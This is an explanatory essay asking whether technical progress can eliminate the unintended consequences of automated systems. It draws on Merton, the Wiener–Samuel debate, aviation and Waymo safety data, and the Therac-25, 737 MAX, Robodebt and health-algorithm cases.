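# Can technical progress eliminate the unintended consequences of automated systems?

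## What is an unintended consequence, and what would eliminating it mean?

An unintended consequence of an automated system is an effect that the people who built, deployed or instructed the system did not aim for, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Autopilots, programs that calculate welfare benefits and AI assistants that book flights all have such effects, some trivial and some fatal. Engineers have spent decades improving these systems, and some people think unintended effects are defects that enough progress will remove. Others think some of these effects come from what people ask for, or from how the world reacts to a machine that works, so somebody will always have to watch, judge and step in.

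A navigation app might find a driver a quicker way home through a quiet residential street, saving four minutes. Then a few thousand other drivers get the same advice, the street fills with cars, and the route is no longer quicker. Nobody at the company intended this. A more accurate map would not have prevented it, because the map was right. Whether a better app could have prevented it depends on what people want the app to do and for whom.

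An automated system is a machine or program that carries out all or part of a task without a person performing each step. The term covers both thermostats and AI agents, which are AI models with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or changing files. Capability is how hard a task a system can complete, and researchers usually measure it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. Suppose two agents each complete 95 of 100 flight bookings. On the remaining five, one stops and reports a problem, while the other buys the wrong tickets. The two agents have the same measured capability, but the first is more reliable.

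A specification is the goal, rule or requirement that people set for a system. It often contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they really want, such as driving time for a good journey. Human oversight means people checking, approving, interrupting or correcting what a system does. A human is in the loop if an action takes effect only after a person approves it, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. A driver following a navigation app is in the loop, since the car turns only when the driver turns the wheel. Someone monitoring a car that steers itself is on the loop. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulties of this kind of job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

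### Merton's five sources

The standard analysis of why deliberate action goes wrong is *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published in 1936. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reports that sociologists almost unanimously credit the paper with launching their debate on the subject. Merton lists five causes of unanticipated consequences: ignorance, error, the pull of immediate interest, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict. "Unanticipated" is narrower than "unintended". A doctor who prescribes a drug may know that it causes drowsiness without intending that effect. Merton was explaining failures of foresight, so his list leaves out most of the side effects that people foresee and accept.

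Technology can help most with unintended consequences that come from ignorance. People act on partial knowledge, sometimes because the knowledge does not exist and often because getting it would take longer than the decision allows. Sensors, simulations and faster computers shorten that time. Mica lists complexity as a source alongside ignorance, and the distinction matters for machines because more data can supply a missing fact, but each new machine also adds a part that everything else can interact with.

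Merton's main example of error was habit, in which people repeat what worked before without checking that conditions are still the same. Computers remove a good deal of human error because they do not tire or lose count, but they can still apply an old policy in new circumstances. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which they built or tested it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a mild early case of the same failing. Most checkers programs of the day applied one strategy throughout the game and played clumsily once few pieces remained, because getting into position then mattered more than direct attack. Once someone had noticed this unintended effect, technical progress could remove it by having the program work out a separate policy for the nearly empty board, as Wiener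 recognized.

Technical progress does much less about immediate interest and basic values. Merton used "immediate interest" to mean wanting a near result so badly that one does not consider the later ones. A company that ships a product despite its own engineers' warnings already has the information, and software can show a manager the later harm without making the manager care about it. He used "basic values" to mean acting out of duty without considering the consequences. His example was Protestant asceticism, which demanded work and thrift. These produced wealth, which then undermined the asceticism.

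Technical progress could reduce or worsen the unintended consequences of predictions. Merton pointed to Marx's forecast that workers would sink into misery, which helped to spur workers to organise and so slowed the process he had forecast. Better forecasting may aggravate this problem because people act on forecasts they trust. If an app correctly reports that a street is empty, for example, drivers can fill it. A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction before publishing, but this requires a model of how the public will respond as well as a model of the roads.

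### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Merton wrote about human action. In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* over whether machines that learn add a danger of their own. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a checkers program that learned to beat him.

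Wiener's essay, first given as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, disputed the common claim that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always interfere and change its course. He used checkers programs as evidence. A simple program scores each possible move with fixed weights for such things as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also stops from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and recalculates which weights would have correlated best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that could be quite unforeseen.

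Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but he worried that they might understand it only long after it had finished, when criticism is useless. A working off-switch is not enough either, because the operator needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. If nobody can interfere in time, Wiener concluded, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He had held some version of this view for over a decade. Pessimists Archive's *The Original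 AI Doomer* describes an essay he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the paper never ran, predicting that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of work on making AI systems pursue the aims people really have, traces the concern back to the 1960 passage.

In an extract from his September reply, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, barring an infrequent malfunction, puts out nothing "which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to show are ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought that believing otherwise meant believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion. He did not soften this view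 in later writing. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on Wiener's work for the mathematician P. R. Masani, judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Samuel's argument works only if whatever follows from a programmer's rules counts as a "subsidiary" intention of the programmer. His own program found moves that he had not thought of, and he has to say he intended each of them. This is a defensible account of where a machine's behaviour comes from, and it holds people responsible for that behaviour, as Samuel wanted. But it gives no reason to expect the behaviour to be welcome. The bottle manufacturer went bankrupt even though everything the factory did followed from the manufacturer's own instructions. Samuel's wording also fits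 present AI models poorly, because engineers choose the training data and objective but do not write the rules by which the finished model works.

Wiener assumes that a machine acts faster than the people in charge of it can respond and that its actions are hard to undo. Both conditions vary from case to case. The bottle factory is a weak example, because six months is not fast, and an owner who counted his stock every Friday would have stopped the line in time. Where a process is slow, visible and reversible, people can give a machine an imperfect purpose and correct it as they go. Nuclear weapons fit Wiener's argument far better. Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president who launched bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. Missiles were more advanced but left less room for correction, because the decision to attack had to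 be made within minutes and nobody could call a missile back.

Wiener and Samuel were closer on blame than their tone suggests. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who do not realise what machines can and cannot do. Samuel endorsed an earlier Wiener paper that attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". They disagreed about whether people who make such mistakes will discover them soon enough to repair them, and Samuel's point that machines lack a will is not relevant to that question.

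### Four kinds of unintended effect

The exchange groups together events that have different causes. Sorting unintended effects into four kinds helps distinguish them, though a single accident can involve more than one kind.

- The system errs, meaning that it fails at its own specification. The navigation app directs a driver onto a bridge that closed last month. Greater capability helps most directly here.
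- The system does what people specified but not what they meant. The bottle factory belongs here, and so does Wiener's grimmest case, a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so its makers would have to use war games. If the scoring rules of the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and lose the country. Making it better at the game does not help.
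- Parts that each work interact badly. Hong tells of residents of Pomona, California, whose automatic garage doors flew open when the military test-launched missiles nearby, and who worried that opening a garage might launch one. As far as the story goes, the doors and the missiles were all in working order.
- Many systems together change the world around them. The crowded residential street is a small instance. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, by Hong's figures, and critics in the 1960s feared a rise in unemployment that no single buyer of a computer had aimed at.

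Speed also causes trouble in this last case, but here the process is slower than the person supervising it. Wiener noted that difficulties arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. His example was the individual scientist, who sees only a small part of a process in which fifty years count as a day. A city's traffic or a labour market also shifts over years, so a person who supervises one system within it may see nothing wrong on any given day.

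### Reducing and eliminating

The claim that technical progress can eliminate unintended effects is much stronger than the claim that it makes them less frequent, but people often offer evidence for the weaker claim as if it settled the stronger one. A falling accident rate does not show that the rate can reach zero, and a new accident is consistent with a rate that is still falling.

A short calculation shows how much the claims differ. Let *p* be the probability that one use of a system has a given unintended effect, and *N* the number of uses. The expected number of such effects is *pN*, and if the uses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million and a million uses a day, the effect occurs once a day on average, and the chance of seeing it on a given day is about 63%. If engineers cut *p* tenfold but the better system attracts ten times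 as much use, the average daily count stays the same. Anyone who reports a reduction therefore has to say whether it is in the rate per use, the number of incidents or the total harm.

Elimination is a coherent goal, and engineers have achieved it in some places. Wiener distinguished games like tic-tac-toe, which have a complete theory because a player can survey every possibility, from chess, checkers, war and business, which had none. But in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers ends in a draw, and a program that follows their solution never loses. Technology can therefore reduce the probability of an unwanted result to zero when there is a closed set of rules and an exactly stated outcome. Having no effect that a system's makers, owners or users would regret is not an exactly stated outcome, because nobody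 can list all such effects, and many of them lie, as Wiener put it, "outside the frame of the strategy of the game".

Wiener also had a more general reason for doubt. A chess player needs tactics, a strategy that governs the tactics, considerations for choosing the strategy, and a view of how far back past games are still a guide. Each level requires studying a longer past than the one below it, and he thought it futile to search for a policy that is best at every level. He expected that "for a long time at least" the brain would stay ahead of the machine at some level, even as that level moved upwards. This analogy and forecast prove nothing about current systems. Still, anyone who believes that unintended consequences can be eliminated must deny that every method for correcting a machine rests on assumptions that can themselves go out of date.

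Even if the rate of unintended consequences never reaches zero, it does not follow that people must always supervise automated systems. Lifts occasionally fail, but they run without attendants because failures are rare and an attendant would prevent few of them. Permanent human oversight is justified only if supervisors catch enough of the remaining unintended consequences to be worth their cost.

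### Why the intention has to come first

Identifying an unintended consequence depends on knowing what people intended, and their accounts after the event are unreliable. Merton warned in 1936 that people may claim to have intended an outcome when they didn't, like the rider who was thrown from his horse and declared that he was simply dismounting. A firm can just as easily do the opposite and call a harm unintended after expecting and accepting it.

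In the bottle factory example, whether the surplus was unintended depends on what counts as evidence of the owner's intention. If only the specification counts, the owner intended the surplus, and by definition no system can do what was specified but not what was meant. Samuel's argument tends toward this view. If whatever the owner wishes after his bankruptcy counts, every loss is unintended, including one from a slump in demand that no factory program could have influenced, and eliminating unintended consequences is impossible by definition.

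A fair test therefore needs a record made before the system starts. It should list the purpose (profit) separately from the instruction (make bottles), along with the side effects that the people responsible foresee and accept. It should also identify whose purpose it is, because a fraudster who has an AI agent write deceptive emails gets what he intended, but the company that built the agent does not. Even a careful record will have gaps, since few factory owners would think to write down that they want to sell the bottles. The best we can do for those gaps is to ask how the people concerned would have answered beforehand, and they can disagree about that in good faith.

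## Have better machines made automated systems safer so far?

Commercial aviation has the best long record for answering this question, because crashes are clearly unintended and investigators have studied accidents for as long as jets have carried passengers. Airlines now make about twenty times as many jet flights a year as in 1965, and each flight is far less likely to be fatal.

### Four generations of jet

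Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations, mostly by cockpit automation. The table gives the last ten-year average accident rate for each generation.

| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
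| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Envelope protection software in those computers blocks commands that would stall the aircraft or otherwise take it outside safe limits.

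The rate falls by a factor of about sixty from the top of the table to the bottom, but the rows cover different periods. Airbus plots a generation only for years in which that generation made more than a million flights, so the figure for generation 1 mostly reflects flying in the 1970s, with the airports, radar and training of the time. Generations 3 and 4 are a fairer comparison because both figures cover 2016 to 2025, when the two kinds of aircraft flew in the same airspace under the same regulators. Generation 4's rate was a bit less than a third of generation 3's.

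Even that comparison reflects more than differences in cockpit technology. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents in 2025, all involving generation 3 jets. One was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter near Washington. The other two were freighters aged 32 and 34, one of which lost an engine from its wing on take-off. Generation 3 aircraft are older on average, and envelope protection does not prevent an engine from detaching. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Airbus places the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017 and whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in generation 3.

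Both manufacturers leave out the deadliest crash of 2025, that of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet settled its cause. Including it would raise the rate for generation 4, to which the 787 belongs, by less than 0.01. The trend would hold, but a reader who saw only these tables would not know how deadly the year was. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, includes the crash. According to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), the association's accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, while deaths rose from 244 to 394.

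### How much credit do the machines deserve?

The best evidence that technology itself saved lives is that some of the largest declines came in the kinds of accident that new equipment was built to prevent. If airlines and pilots had only become more careful, we might expect most kinds of accident to decline at a similar pace. Airbus reports that fatal crashes in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground or water were 87% rarer per flight in generation 3, which introduced terrain warnings and map displays, than in generation 2. Fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in generation 4, which introduced envelope protection, than in generation 3. Airbus' *Accident Rates* lists no fatal loss of control in a generation 4 jet in the past decade.

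The 87% is the weaker of these two figures because training and safety requirements changed over the same period. Generation 3 entered service in 1980, and in the same decade airlines made crew resource management standard. This training teaches pilots to share work, speak up and question a captain who is making a mistake, and it also prevents crews from flying into hillsides. In the 1990s the industry began requiring airlines to look for hazards before an accident exposed them. Airbus, which has little reason to understate what its aircraft contributed, attributes "a notable part" of the overall improvement to regulation, safety culture and training, but doesn't say how large a part.

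I doubt that anyone could say exactly how much of the improvement in safety came from better machines and how much from accident investigations, because each depends on the other. In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 flew into a mountain in Virginia, and US regulators then required large airliners to carry terrain-warning equipment. The equipment prevented later crashes, but it was in the cockpits because of the investigation and the rule. Late investigations therefore matter to engineers as well as to lawyers and grieving families, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports IATA's complaint that they are holding back safety improvements.

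Nearly all of these aircraft also had two pilots on board. Aviation shows that better machines are much safer than worse ones when trained people are watching them, but it cannot show how safe the same machines would be alone.

### Waymo's injury record

Driverless taxis come closer to that test. Waymo runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat, although remote staff can give guidance when the software can't determine what to do. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death per mile than human drivers.

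Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark and published the method in peer-reviewed journals. They divided the number of police-recorded crashes in the areas where Waymo operates by official estimates of the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. They raised the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, as estimated by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They then weighted each district by how much Waymo drives in it, since people crash more often in dense districts. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

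Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, avoided that allowance. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes that self-driving companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78% of them. They compared the remaining Waymo crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, with police records of human drivers, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds and 81% fewer with injuries.

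The 81% reduction is based on only 14 Waymo crashes with known injuries. Seven more had injuries of unknown severity or no confirmed injuries, but counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave a reduction of about 72%. The results vary more between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The two studies also give very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who covered the wider urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, put it at 1.27. A figure for a single city is therefore hard to interpret unless its benchmark is stated.

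The insurers' study is not fully independent of Waymo, because it had to use the mileage that the company chooses to publish. The study also lists some limitations. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a machine can beat it and still drive worse than a sober person paying attention. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes involved an empty car, which has nobody inside to hurt. No one died in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance, so we can't conclude much about deaths. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. I don't think these objections come close to explaining a gap this large. On the streets where it operates, Waymo injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

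Better driving by Waymo's cars could prevent only some of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in 5 of 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in 5 more. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was hit from behind 13 times and hit the other vehicle twice. Even if a driverless car brakes more gently, a distracted driver behind it may still hit it.

### Failures that did not become crashes

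A crash rate covers only collisions, and Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways. Several of the company's most serious problems since late 2025 therefore do not affect the 82% figure.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This precaution works well when one light fails. With so many dark at once, requests piled up faster than people could answer them, and stationary cars added to the jams. Waymo suspended its service and later changed the software to take account of a wider outage. The remote staff were there to make the cars safer, and on that evening there were too few of them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces standards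 for remote staff, and rules that keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

Waymo's cars also drove past school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. No car hit anyone. Waymo said it had installed the correction throughout the fleet by 17 November. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a federal inquiry, opened a year later, into whether the correction worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November.

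The freeway problem followed a similar course. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the day after the last one. More cars entered construction zones on 18 May, and in June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Such a recall usually involves a software update rather than a trip to a garage. According to the notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), the update dates from 16 June and lets cars detect and avoid these zones.

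In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard". The bar lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. Waymo also issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Both covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

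People at Waymo or at a regulator found these faults and decided what to do about them. Waymo deserves some credit for its speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, the company changed its operations on 20 April 2026, the same day an empty car encountered a flooded road. No authority could retrain several thousand human drivers in a day. However, a mistake in an update also reaches every car at once.

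The repeated incidents are evidence that engineers don't always fix a fault permanently on the first attempt. They are weaker evidence that the corrections failed, because Waymo's mileage has grown very quickly, and a correction that prevented nine in ten incursions could still leave enough to alarm a regulator.

### Safer per use, more harm in total

Suppose a product fails once in a million uses and people use it 100,000 times a year. Its engineers make it ten times safer, and partly because of that, people use it a hundred times as often. Then the same thing happens again. At each stage, if *p* is the chance of failure per use and *N* is the number of uses per year, the expected number of failures per year is *pN*, and the chance of a year with none is (1 − *p*)^*N*.

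| Uses a year | Risk per use | Expected failures a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |

If each failure does the same damage, total harm rises tenfold at every step, even though each user becomes safer. Engineers can truthfully report a hundredfold improvement even when the total number of failures has risen a hundredfold.

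The last column is based on the assumption that failures are independent, which is doubtful when every copy of a product runs the same software. A shared fault makes failures cluster. The long-run average can stay the same, but there will be more quiet years and some much worse ones, so a few years without trouble are less reassuring than if the machines failed independently.

Safety can improve faster than use grows. Boeing compares the past decade of jet travel with the one before it and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%, so the number of fatal accidents fell by about half. Departures would have had to rise to two and a half times their earlier number to cancel the gain.

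Waymo's effect on total injuries depends on whether its miles replace human driving or add to it. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could reduce or reverse their benefit if they add traffic. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so injuries would rise only if the cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced. That threshold would be lower with a benchmark less favourable to Waymo.

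Eliminating accidents altogether is much harder, even in aviation, where Airbus calls zero accidents the industry's collective goal. If generation 4 jets had made all 35.2 million flights in 2025 at their present fatal accident rate, we would expect about 1.4 fatal accidents a year, and only about one year in four would pass without any. Airbus expects passenger traffic to grow by about 3.6% a year, which doubles it in twenty years. If flights grow as fast, that rate will have to halve over the same period to keep the number of fatal accidents the same.

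Generation 4 jets have gone ten years without a fatal loss of control, but this does not show that the risk is zero. They could have done so by luck if the true rate were one such crash in 100 million flights, or about one every five years at the number of flights they made in 2025.

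## Why do systems that work as designed still cause harm?

Much of the equipment that made jets safer did so by failing less often than what it replaced or by catching pilots' mistakes. Neither improvement helps when every part of a system does what its designers asked and people still get hurt. Four well-documented cases come close to this pattern, though the software in the first was plainly faulty. The questions for each case are which component failed, who knew of the hazard beforehand, and whether a more capable component would have prevented the harm.

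### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a cancer treatment machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, some of whom died. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that little is known about how AECL wrote and tested the software because nobody officially investigated. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account.

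The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target in its path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical locks prevented this. The manufacturer, AECL, left most of these off the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the settings.

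In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, then corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it miss changes typed during that time, so only quick corrections caused the fault. The machine fired the strong beam meant for X-rays with the turntable set for electrons. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads and, by later estimates, received between 16,500 and 25,000. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

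Nobody at AECL seems to have known about the error, but the company had plenty of warning that something was wrong. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. After the first overdose, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL told him it could not. After the second, in Ontario, the company blamed a switch, replaced it without reproducing the fault, and said the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

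Correct code would have prevented the Tyler overdoses, but it would have had to be correct everywhere. A different error caused the last known overdose, at Yakima in Washington State. A counter there returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped a check on the turntable. The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler error, but its separate circuits cut in, and the only damage was some blown fuses. Those crude circuits gave better protection than more sophisticated software did because they worked independently of the software.

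Leveson and Turner wrote that in most accidents involving computers, the code met its requirements, but the requirements were incomplete. They considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because coding errors contributed to them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, and this change made the aircraft handle badly in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two sensors near the nose measured the angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

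In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a Lion Air MAX with a reconditioned sensor that read too high. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down while the pilots struggled against it, until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cut-off switches that had saved the aircraft. The following day the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board, after MCAS had activated more than 20 times. In March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people.

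A sensor failed in both crashes. The software responded to the false readings as Boeing had programmed it to, but that response violated Boeing's own requirement that MCAS "not interfere with dive recovery".

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what Boeing's staff knew. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it from about 600,000 pages of records.

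- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, where the limit had been 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed.
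- In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot, engineers asked about repeated activation and about false sensor readings. A meeting concluded that there was no need to redesign.

The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the simulator result. Boeing could also have lost nearly $400 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft in that case. Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more scrutiny and training, so they agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing then got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

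In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) quotes Boeing's response to the report, in which the company said it had "learned many hard lessons".

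A better sensor would have made such crashes rarer, but comparing the two sensors already on the aircraft would have reduced the risk far more. Boeing knew how to do this because it had put a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and with less force, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

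### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It began in 2015 and was largely automated by the end of 2016. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023.

The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. Where the two sources disagreed, the department asked the person to explain the difference, which sometimes involved jobs they had left years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, the program divided the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

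Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Say the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full A$500. But averaging her earnings over the whole year gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which cuts her entitlement to A$50. The program calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

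The program did the division correctly, and no component failed. In late 2014, before the scheme started, government lawyers had advised that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal overturned debts based on it, but the government neither appealed to a court nor changed the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid. By the time a judge approved a settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

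A faster or more reliable computer would only have sent more of these demands. Better data would have helped, and large Australian employers have reported wages to the tax office every payday since 2018. But the department could have obtained payslips from employers, as its staff had often done before. Collecting them took time and would have produced fewer debts, and the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

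### The algorithm that predicted costs

Many American hospitals and insurers have used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. One widely used algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care over the following year. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records from 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital.

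The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above that score. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

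The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a score that predicted health as well as cost. The manufacturer had found in its own national data that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new score cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

As in Robodebt, no component failed, but it is less clear here that anybody knew of the problem. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy was hiding it. Forecasting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem, because the costs themselves reflected unequal care. The correction was to predict something other than cost, but even the replacement is a proxy, because a hospital can count only the conditions that a doctor has diagnosed.

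### Are such accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex he meant that parts affect each other in ways the operators cannot see or expect, and by tightly coupled that one event follows another with too little time or slack for anyone to step in.

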